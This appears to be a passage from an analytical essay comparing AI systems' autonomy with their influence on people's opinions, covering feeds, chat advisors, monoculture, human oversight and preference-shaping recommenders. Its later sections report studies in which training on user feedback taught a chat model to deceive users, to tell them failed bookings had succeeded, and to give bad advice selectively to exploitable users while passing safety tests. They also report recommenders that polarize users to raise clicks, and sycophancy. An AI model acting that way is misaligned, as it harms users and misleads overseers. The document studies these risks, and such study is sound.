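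The sealed warehouse robot and the printed map confirm the third premise, though autonomy and influence may still rise together in practice. Morris and colleagues expect more capable models to make higher autonomy levels possible, and more capable models may also be better at changing people's minds. Even if the two are correlated, a system's autonomy level isn't enough to determine its influence.

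The second premise can be written as a product:

*A* = *N* × *f* × *e* × *r* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of people, *f* the number of exposures per person, *e* the change that one exposure causes, and *r* the share of that change that lasts. *c* is 1 if everyone moves in the same direction and 0 if half move one way and half the other by the same amount. Suppose 100 million people each see 1,000 political posts a year, each post moves their support for higher public spending by 0.0002 points on a ten-point scale, and a tenth of the change lasts. Each person then ends the year 0.02 points from where they would have been. The formula assumes that the thousandth post has as much effect as the first, which is doubtful.

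### Three invented systems

We can compare that feed with a chat advisor and an agent on the same ten-point scale. The numbers are invented, and all the changes go in the same direction. The advisor shifts 10 million people by an average of 0.1 points. Local campaigners use the agent. Each campaigner tells it to win people over, and it picks five people, writes to them, answers their replies and shifts each of them by one point.

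| System | People affected | Average shift | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100 million | 0.02 | 2 million |
| Chat advisor | 10 million | 0.1 | 1 million |
| Agent with 100,000 users | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Agent with 1 million users | 5 million | 1 | 5 million |

With 100,000 users, the agent has the least total influence, even though it changes each person it contacts fifty times as much as the feed does. It passes the advisor at 200,000 users and the feed at 400,000, and with a million users it is well ahead of both. Its autonomy level stays the same throughout, so ranking systems by influence can give a different order from ranking them by autonomy. The example can't show that the two orders differ for real systems, because the result depends on the numbers chosen. Experiments on feeds and chatbots have measured some of the real numbers.

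A total like this is useful only if the outcome depends on the sum, as it roughly does in a referendum. Suppose opinions are spread evenly along the scale and everyone above the midpoint votes yes. The feed's shift of 0.02 points moves 0.2% of its users past the midpoint, or 200,000 votes. The smaller agent moves 10% of its 500,000 contacts past the midpoint, or 50,000 votes. The ratio is four to one, as in the table.

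Other outcomes occur only past a threshold. Suppose people give up their jobs to campaign full time only if their opinion shifts by at least half a point. If the feed moves every user by 0.02, it produces no full-time campaigners, while the agent could produce up to 500,000. But the feed's average would also be 0.02 if 2% of its users moved a full point and the rest didn't move, and that would put 2 million people over the threshold. We therefore can't tell from the average alone how worried to be. Severe harm often has such a threshold, which is one reason to watch agents closely regardless of their total influence.

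### Whether tiny effects add up

Adding effects across people is different from adding them over time. A sceptic may confuse the two by arguing that an effect of 0.02 points on a ten-point scale is negligible, and therefore still negligible when added across a hundred million people.

Effects on individuals can simply be added up across people, provided that the effect is real and the system causes it. In the standard example, the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.034. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, point out that this corresponds to a fall in risk from 1.71% to 0.93%, which would be 7,800 fewer heart attacks in a million people. *Meaningful Associations Redux* likewise lists reach among the things that can make a small effect important, along with steady accumulation over time and grave outcomes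 such as death.

Multiplying by 100 million also multiplies any error in the estimate. If researchers estimate the feed's effect at 0.02 points, give or take 0.03, the total could be anywhere from −1 million to 5 million, so they wouldn't know whether it was positive or negative. The aspirin figure is persuasive because the trials counted heart attacks directly, in people who had or hadn't taken the drug.

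Small effects are much less certain to add up over time. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues complain that psychologists often cite one mechanism that could make a small effect grow and ignore those that could shrink it. An effect can grow through repetition or by spreading to other people, as when a Facebook message encouraging people to vote also changed whether their close friends voted. It can shrink as people get used to it, resist pressure, or gradually return to where they started. All of these mechanisms can operate at once.

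Habituation alone could reverse the order in the example. If each political post has 1% less effect than the one before, a thousand posts have about the same total effect as a hundred at full strength. The feed's total then falls from 2 million to 200,000, well below the smaller agent's. Studying only the first post would not show which of these totals is right.

Berggren and Flake dispute the best-known argument for accumulation, a baseball example. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a player's batting average explains only about 0.3% of the variance in the result of a single turn at bat, even though good batters clearly matter over a season. Berggren and Flake reply that this example in effect guarantees accumulation, because a batting average is the long-run result of single turns at bat. Most causes in psychology compete with other stable causes. If just 5% of the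 remaining variance comes from such causes, the share explained after 1,000 trials is about 6%, compared with about 75% in Abelson's version. The share can even fall over time if part of the original effect was temporary.

That is a good reason to doubt that a feed's small effect will eventually make it the main cause of differences in people's politics. It is a weaker objection to the totals in the table, because explained variance and total shift are different quantities. A feed that moved every user by exactly 0.02 points would shift the average by that amount but explain none of the differences between users.

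The burden of proof is on those who claim that small effects accumulate. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* says they should offer evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. It cites research on the Implicit Association Test, a reaction-time test of unconscious attitudes, whose proponents have long claimed that its small effects build up but have not been able to show this. For feeds, such evidence would come from measuring people after a year of use rather than multiplying one week's effect by 52.

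### One advisor or ten thousand

Direction can matter as much as size. Suppose 10,000 human financial advisers each tell their clients how much of their savings to put into shares. Every adviser is biased. Some recommend a few percentage points too much and others too little, with no overall tilt, and the biases have a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, of 5 points. If the biases are independent and the advisers have equally many clients, the SD of the average bias is

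5 / √10,000 = 0.05 points

so the errors almost entirely cancel across the market. Now let all the clients switch to a single chat advisor that is exactly as biased as a typical human adviser. Its bias has nothing to cancel against, so the whole market is typically off by about 5 points, or a hundred times as much. The average client's advice is no worse than before. The chat advisor is no more persuasive than the people it replaced, and it is certainly no more autonomous.

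The factor of a hundred depends on the advisers being independent, and human advisers aren't. They take the same exams and read the same newspapers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this point about hiring managers, who tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a non-native accent. If each pair of biases has a correlation ρ, the SD of the average of *n* biases is

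σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

where σ is the SD of a single bias. With 10,000 advisers and σ = 5, this gives:

| Correlation between advisers' biases | Typical bias of the whole market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 points |
| 0.1 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 2.7 points |
| 1 (everyone uses the same advisor) | 5 points |

So even a modest correlation among the humans reduces the difference from a factor of a hundred to two or three. That is still a large effect, given that its only cause is everyone asking the same source.

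Competition between chat advisors would help only if their biases differed. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If chat advisors' financial biases were that similar, dividing the clients equally among three of them would lower the typical market bias from 5 points to only 4.6, compared with 2.9 if the three advisors' biases were independent.

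The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the similarity. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors the same way. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any prejudice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly avoids this problem by checking how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This happens often, and more often among more accurate models, so better models may not bring more variety.

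A shared bias also has to reach people to count as influence. Spiro looked for signs of this influence on Metaculus, a forecasting website, by comparing forecasts of the same events before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but no more than the facts explained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and people who forecast for fun are presumably harder to sway than most.

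Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In the founding paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than any member's own judgement and no unusual shock occurs. Each firm makes a sensible choice when it adopts a better hiring algorithm, but together the firms lose the benefit of assessing candidates in different ways.

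Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated this concern. When a fixed number of firms hire a fixed number of people, the same number of candidates end up without a job however the firms choose. A shared algorithm can also pool information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged the firms' estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately, though an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. Discrimination is also easier to find when a single algorithm produces every ranking.

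The first of these defences doesn't apply to influence, since there is no fixed number of people who can hold an opinion. The last one does apply, because once someone noticed the chat advisor's 5-point bias, a developer could correct it for every client with one update, while retraining 10,000 human advisers would take much longer.

Markets can weaken a monoculture in ways that probably don't apply to beliefs. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The models' consensus is extreme on the first day, but how long it lasts depends on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. Popular carriers can fill up or charge more, whereas an opinion doesn't become harder to hold as more people adopt it.

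A feed is a less obvious case of monoculture than a chat advisor, because it shows different posts to different people. Using the same software for everyone doesn't guarantee that everyone moves the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made decision-makers' outcomes more similar, but sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Suppose the feed in the example moved 60 million users up by 0.02 points and 40 million down by the same amount. Its net influence on the average would be 400,000, which is less than the smaller agent's, so it would be a poor tool for winning a referendum even though it changed many people.

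### The doctor who sees fifty scans

Defenders of low-autonomy systems can reply that a person still makes the decision. The protection this gives depends on what that person gets to see.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day, ten of which show a tumour. Software picks the 50 most suspicious scans and sends them to a doctor, who makes every diagnosis herself. The software ranks low on most autonomy scales because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. If its 50 scans include eight of the ten tumours, the doctor can reject any of the 42 false alarms. But however careful she is, she can't find the other two tumours, because she never sees those scans.

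The doctor with the 50 scans is in a worse position than the physician in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example, who reviews a medical AI's suggested diagnosis and can examine the patient and disagree. Users of a feed are in much the same position as the doctor, because they freely choose what to read from what the feed shows them but don't know what it left out.

A machine's recommendation can change how people weigh evidence, even when they have all of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares software that recommends an answer with software that only helps people explore the evidence. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who got a recommendation settled for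 less evidence, which an audit of accuracy alone would have missed. Expertise doesn't always protect people from this influence. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that someone can remain responsible for the final decision while the system redirects their attention and confidence. People do not necessarily accept whatever a machine suggests, but a person's signature on a decision is weak evidence that they judged it independently.

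Human approval becomes an even weaker check when there are many actions to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a person who has to approve every action soon starts approving them by reflex. Governments rely on such approvals anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in 2022 Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required.

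The user is usually the one overseeing a chat advisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the companies that make these products tell users to check important information themselves. But people often consult a chat advisor because they don't know the answer, and if the advice changes what they want, they will judge it by those changed preferences.

Approval is still worth having, because a doctor who must sign before treatment starts can stop a dangerous drug from reaching a patient, and an accountant who must approve payments can stop a fraudulent one. It works best when the approver has time, the power to refuse, and some evidence that the system didn't select. The hospital could give its doctor 20 random scans a day from the 950 that the software rejected. If two of those 950 show tumours, she has about a 4% chance of finding one on a given day and a 72% chance of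 finding at least one within 30 days. These checks would be far too slow to save most of the patients whose tumours the software misses, but the hospital would learn from them that the software is missing some. The doctor could never learn this by approving the scans the software picked.

### Whose influence it is

Some people object that software has no influence of its own, and that a feed's influence belongs to the company that runs it or to the people who write the posts.

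They are largely right that the blame falls on people, as it falls on the cartographer rather than the map. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from humans to the system, and they compare the people behind it to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone. They also call for attention to the pressures on developers, such as a company culture of shipping quickly. But a regulator who wants to hold a company responsible for its feed's effects must still find out what those effects are.

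The role of a post's author raises a different problem, because several causes can each be necessary for the same effect. Suppose a post changes 1,000 minds if the feed promotes it and 50 if the feed doesn't. The author's influence is 1,000 compared with a world without the post, and the feed's influence is 950 compared with a feed that doesn't promote it. These figures add up to 1,950, though only 1,000 people changed their minds, because each figure comes from a different comparison. They therefore aren't shares of a fixed total, and crediting the author with all 1,000 doesn't reduce the feed's influence to zero.

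The objection also applies to agents. If a feed's influence belongs to its operator, then the campaigning agent's influence belongs to the campaigners who instructed it, and neither system has any. The comparison would then be between one company and 100,000 campaigners, who are unlikely to agree. If half of them want more public spending and half want less, their agents' efforts cancel out on average, apart from any slant the underlying model gives them all. A company that sets one ranking rule for 100 million people has no such internal opposition.

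### Users who can leave

Nobody has to use a feed. If its influence were bad for people, the objection goes, they would close their accounts.

Users' ability to leave only partly limits a system's influence, because people leave over things they notice, and hardly anyone would notice a change of 0.02 points over a year. Leaving lowers *N* in the formula, and a company that makes its users miserable should expect to lose some of them. But those who leave keep any lasting part of the change, and they may be no better off if they move to a competitor that ranks posts in much the same way.

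Many users say they spend more time on such platforms than they want to, which suggests that staying is not always an endorsement. To explain this, Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that people quickly recognize an agent that has a body and moves by itself. A jogger who meets a growling dog, for example, takes a different path. People are less wary of a video recommender because it has no body and appears only as a list of thumbnails, even though it is very good at pursuing an objective, such as watch time, that may conflict with their own plans. Crook admits there is only suggestive evidence that users would come to less harm if they recognized what they were dealing with. Researchers could test this fairly easily with a warning label.

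The difficulty of opting out is, however, one reason to worry more about agents. The five people whom the campaigning agent contacts never signed up for it, so they have no account to close. They can ignore its messages if they realize an agent is sending them.

### Whether a feed is already autonomous

The last objection is that feeds have great influence but also a lot of autonomy. No human reviews a feed's millions of selections, so perhaps it should be graded near the top of the scale rather than at Level 2, and its influence would then be unsurprising.

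Crook's paper rates a typical recommender on eight properties that various disciplines associate with agency, rather than classifying it as an agent or not. The example is a video recommender trained to maximize watch time.

| Property | Meaning | Crook's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular outcomes | High |
| Structural coherence | Parts that work together | High |
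| Learning | Behaviour that depends on experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Behaviour that depends on context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without an outside prompt | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on its own goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Having a body in an environment | Very low |

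Crook gives the recommender some credit for autonomy because it chooses videos without supervision. But Crook marks it down more for being reactive, since it does nothing until a user opens the app. This seems a little harsh for platforms that send notifications, which start interactions the user didn't ask for.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "autonomy" means. A feed has a lot of autonomy if the word means running without anyone's approval, but rather little if it means starting things unprompted. The definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* could support either answer, depending on whether a click counts as user involvement.

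If the feed moves to the top of the scale, it can no longer serve as the argument's main example. The conclusion still holds, because the chat advisor stays near the bottom under either meaning of autonomy. It answers only when asked, and the person reads each answer before acting on it. In the invented example, it still has twice the influence of the agent with 100,000 users.

The boundary between recommenders and agents is also shifting. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) surveys recommenders built as agents, with memory and tools. Some divide the work among several specialized agents, such as a planner and a critic. If a platform replaced its ranking model with one of these systems and people still saw much the same posts, the recommender's autonomy level would probably rise while its influence stayed the same.

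## How training leads feeds and chatbots to shape preferences

How much a recommender changes people probably depends more on what its developers train it to maximize than on how they organize the software. A feed trained to get clicks can sometimes get more by changing its users' preferences than by catering to the ones they already have, even if nobody at the company wants that.

Whether training produces a feed that shapes users' preferences depends partly on the horizon, meaning how many later clicks count towards each decision. A myopic recommender shows whatever is most likely to get the next click. Reinforcement learning (RL) can work over longer horizons. The system tries different sequences of posts on many users, and training makes it more likely to repeat the sequences that earned the most total reward.

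### A two-evening example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a woman opens a video app once an evening. Some evenings she wants gardening, on others music or football, and the feed can't predict which, so she clicks on its best guess half the time. If it showed her a true-crime serial instead, she would click only 30% of the time at first, but seeing it once would leave her wanting true crime every evening, and she would then click 90% of the time.

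| What the feed shows | First evening | Second evening | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best guess at her present tastes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| True crime | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A myopic feed, which counts only the first evening's clicks, shows her its best guess because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A feed trained on total clicks over both evenings shows her true crime instead, and gets 20% more clicks by making her easier to predict. Training can produce this behavior without any engineer knowing anything about true crime.

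Engineers usually reduce later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. True crime then earns the higher total reward if 0.3 + 0.9γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above 0.5.

The result also depends on how easily her tastes change. If she develops a taste for true crime only when she clicks on it, steering her toward it yields 0.92 clicks over two evenings (0.3 on the first and 0.62 on the second), fewer than serving her present tastes would. Over three evenings, steering yields slightly more, with 1.54 clicks against 1.5.

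Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version, using their model of people whose reward functions can change. They point out that an RL recommender in effect maximizes "real-time reward", which counts each moment as the person rates it at the time. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores −100 in the first round and 100 in every later one, while leaving him alone scores 10 a round. Leaving him alone therefore scores higher over two rounds (20 against 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 against 30). Their theorem covers people with two possible states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, causing the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

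Short horizons can also be unsafe, and Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon will use it even when one with a longer horizon might not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but training then also fails to account for the long-term harm of influence that takes only one.

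### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing people's opinions as part of a strategy for keeping them engaged. User tampering can be *learnable* without the recommender *exploiting* it. It is learnable if the recommender can affect a user's opinions and would get more reward by doing so. The recommender exploits it if it makes different recommendations from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

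User tampering resembles reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the process that scores it, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the remedies don't carry over. In user tampering, the system still earns one point per click, but it changes the user who does the clicking. Several remedies for reward tampering work only if the system's observations carry no information about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. A recommender can't meet that condition because it learns from clicks, which reflect the user's opinions. Another remedy is to reward the feed for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's tastes. If someone then became interested in politics on their own, the feed would keep serving the old mix until somebody updated the model, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the feed caused such a change.

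To see whether a standard algorithm would exploit user tampering, researchers simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two. Whenever the feed shows a user a post from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

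The algorithm learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their political leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. By then the users had moved further left, and it showed them left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist user's opinions alone, since no post could polarize him. The algorithm used the same strategy on simulated users that were not part of its training.

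Showing the strong left user seven or eight right-wing posts loses roughly two clicks. If those posts push him to the 75% ceiling, the feed gains about five clicks over the last 15 posts, for a net gain of about three.

This result is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm can learn to tamper with users' preferences, but very weak evidence about how often real feeds do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their five users, basing it loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own. They also found that a crude rule earned about as much reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. They take this as a warning, because the algorithm kept converging on tampering when an alternative they considered harmless was nearly as good. However, ten random posts would include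 about three from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarized users a little by accident.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

If a recommender can tamper with its users' preferences, a company would want to know how a new one will change them before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate these changes before release and a way to penalize them during training.

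The researchers begin with the platform's records of what it showed people and what they chose. They train a neural network to estimate each person's current preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a *choice model*, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item on offer. They adjust the network until its estimates, put through that formula, predict the choices people actually made. They can then test a new recommender before any real person uses it. The recommender picks some items, the network simulates the person's choice, that choice is added to the person's history, and the cycle repeats. After many simulated runs, the researchers have a forecast of how preferences would change under the new recommender.

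Forecasting a shift in preferences isn't enough to tell whether the shift is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues pick a few "safe" shifts and flag whatever departs from them, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One baseline is the person's initial preferences, which they call very crude because it treats every change as suspect. The other is the "natural" shift, which is how preferences would have changed if the person had seen everything available and chosen freely. No data on such a person exists, so they substitute someone who gets random recommendations. That person still sees what a feed shows them, including a lot that nobody would seek out.

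They measure the distance from a baseline by asking how well the chosen items would have suited the person on the safe path:

*D* = Σ E[ *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item chosen at step *t*, *u*ₜ is the person's preferences under the new recommender, and *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what those preferences would have been on the safe path. Each product is the item's value to someone with those preferences. If the feed has turned a music lover into a true-crime addict, *D* is large because the person now values tonight's true-crime video much more than they would have on the safe path.

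The last step changes the recommender's training reward. The recommender gets credit for engagement under the person's current preferences, and also for how the same items would have rated under the person's initial preferences and under their natural ones. The experiments weight these three terms equally, so a recommender that makes people love things they would never otherwise have liked scores lower on the second and third.

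The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences are represented as directions on a circle. All users start with preferences near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences are near either of two other points choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. The table gives the average totals over ten steps.

| Recommender | Engagement | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by natural preferences | Sum |
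|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender moved nearly everyone's preferences to one of the predictable spots. It got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, with content that was worth about nothing by people's earlier preferences. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, though less far. With the penalty, the RL recommender kept preferences close to the safe paths, and engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would readily accept it.

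Those figures come from a setting where the researchers knew exactly how users' preferences worked. When they trained the recommenders on users simulated by the network and also used the network's estimates to score them, the unpenalized RL recommender's estimated score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The estimates still correctly placed the penalized recommender far higher. A company could therefore use such estimates to compare two recommenders, but it shouldn't assume the scores themselves are accurate.

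Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive, which not every real setting would lead it to do. They also acknowledge that real people's preferences also change because their beliefs about the world change, and that a network might need far more data to capture this. The choice model is the hardest assumption to check, since a click on a car crash, for example, may not reflect a preference worth serving. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers deliberately made the choice model somewhat wrong, but nobody knows the right formula for a real platform.

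The baseline idea has since led to proposals for limits. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests an influence budget that caps how far a system may move a person's expected preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and cumulatively. Without the cumulative cap, a feed could move someone any distance in small enough steps. Whoever sets the budget still has to choose the baseline. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) considers limits that users set themselves. In its mathematical model, people who know that a feed affects their opinions can prevent or restrict unwanted shifts by consuming less of what it recommends, and still benefit from the platform. That works only for people who notice the shift, and the woman in the true-crime example might simply think she had found a new interest.

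### What is known about production systems

Recommenders have traditionally been largely myopic, as Carroll and colleagues (2022) also say, so defenders of feeds can argue that simulations of RL over long horizons have little to do with them. But companies have been lengthening the horizon for years. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system running on YouTube that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into lists optimized for long-term satisfaction.

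Live tests of recommenders involve very large numbers of users, and most of the reported gains are small. One of the main components of YouTube's early RL recommender raised watch time by 0.85%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The short-video company Kuaishou gave a fifth of its users a recommender trained on the long-run value of the relationship between viewers and creators. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). At that scale, even a 0.02% rise in retention means many people. *ConAlign* (2026), also from Kuaishou, states that most changes to a mature recommender have negligible or even negative effects on long-term engagement.

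*RecoMind* (2025) is the exception. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, reinforcement learning produced 15.81% more "long watches" than a myopic policy. But a long watch meant at least ten seconds, and the planning horizon was a single session, so the result doesn't show that a feed can change someone's politics over months.

None of these figures measures whether anyone's tastes changed. People could have watched more because the feed better matched their existing tastes, because it built a habit, or because it changed their tastes, as the true-crime feed does. The survey makes this point about YouTube. The whole case for using RL there was that recommendations change users over time, but the researchers never separated that effect from the effect of showing people different videos.

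In some tests, better matching seems the more likely explanation. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that its developers optimized for people's engagement with a show over 60 days. The recommender seems to have increased engagement by identifying early which new releases people would stick with and recommending those more. Kuaishou's ConAlign improved both retention and the diversity of what people watched, which its developers attribute to recovering interests that the old feed had suppressed. If they are right, a company that wants people to come back next month may do better by widening their tastes than by narrowing them.

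Even if a feed is trained only to predict the next click, it can come to shape people's preferences over a longer period, because engineers also choose between versions of it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, tests each for two months and keeps the one with the best retention. If one version happens to make people more habitual users, the team will tend to keep it and start from it next time. Each model is trained only on the next click, but the team is selecting for effects over two months. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that retraining and tuning could push systems towards long-term manipulation in this way. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody outside a platform can easily check for it. When they wrote, even Twitter, which had published parts of its algorithm, was withholding the trained models an auditor would need most. A company that found evidence of manipulation in its own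 feed would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Companies have deployed long-horizon recommenders, which have modestly raised engagement. It is not known whether these recommenders have also changed what people want, or by how much.

### Chat models trained on approval

Most chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to train a "reward model" that predicts which reply people will prefer. Developers then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use ratings from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up clicks.

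People rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, so the rating includes the reply's effect on them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare standard RLHF to an objective they call "final reward", in which the person judges everything as they are at the end. Bob would fare even worse under this objective than under a feed. One round is enough to make converting him worthwhile, because he would score that round at 100 as a believer but at 10 if left alone.

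Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a chat model could learn manipulation from simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users in therapy conversations who wanted to go back to drugs, and telling customers that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In two-turn conversations about a harmful action the user was considering, it played down the risks, because simulated users who took the action enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards.

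Most worryingly, when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognize them from their background and gave them bad advice while giving everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference from the original model. Adding safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling instead.

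The model is old and weak by today's standards, and every user was simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that a few real people surely do reward bad advice, and that 2% of users was enough to produce the behaviour. That seems fair, although the simulated 2% came with descriptions that made them easier to identify than real people would be. The behaviour did not depend on long horizons. The researchers tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse than with one or two.

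On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down, and the company believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its diagnosis doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because users in its trial liked it. Its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The update changed the default manner of an advisor that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy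 in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week.

### How a small bias in ratings grows

Sycophancy is a chat model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. It mostly strengthens views that people already hold, whereas the true-crime feed replaced them. Earlier studies found that sycophancy often increases after RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this should happen.

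Suppose a user asks a question that contains a false belief, and before RLHF the model agrees with it 40% of the time. Say the reward model gives every agreeing reply Δ points more than every correcting one. In idealized training, the share of agreeing replies afterwards is

*p*e^(βΔ) / (*p*e^(βΔ) + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the starting share and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With Δ = 1, agreement rises from 40% to 64% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 2. With Δ = −1 and β = 1 it falls to 20%. Training can therefore amplify or suppress sycophancy, depending on which kind of reply scores higher. A model that agrees only 1% of the time to begin with, because it is confident of the facts, would still agree less than 3% of the time with Δ = 1 and β = 1.

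The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies comes from raters' choices. In the standard reward model, a one-point gap corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing reply about 73% of the time. Agreeing replies can win a narrow majority in most comparisons and still score lower on average, because the average is taken over log-odds, and a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if agreeing replies win 55% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, correcting replies score higher on average.

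Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added mistakes to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions, so the reward models favoured correction on most of them. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

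Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the prompt writer's mistake. If the second reason matters, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as happens with a thumbs-up button. Users do tend to give higher ratings to conversations that researchers class as disempowering. Hiring more raters may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share the same bias, in which case checking whether they agree with each other won't expose it.

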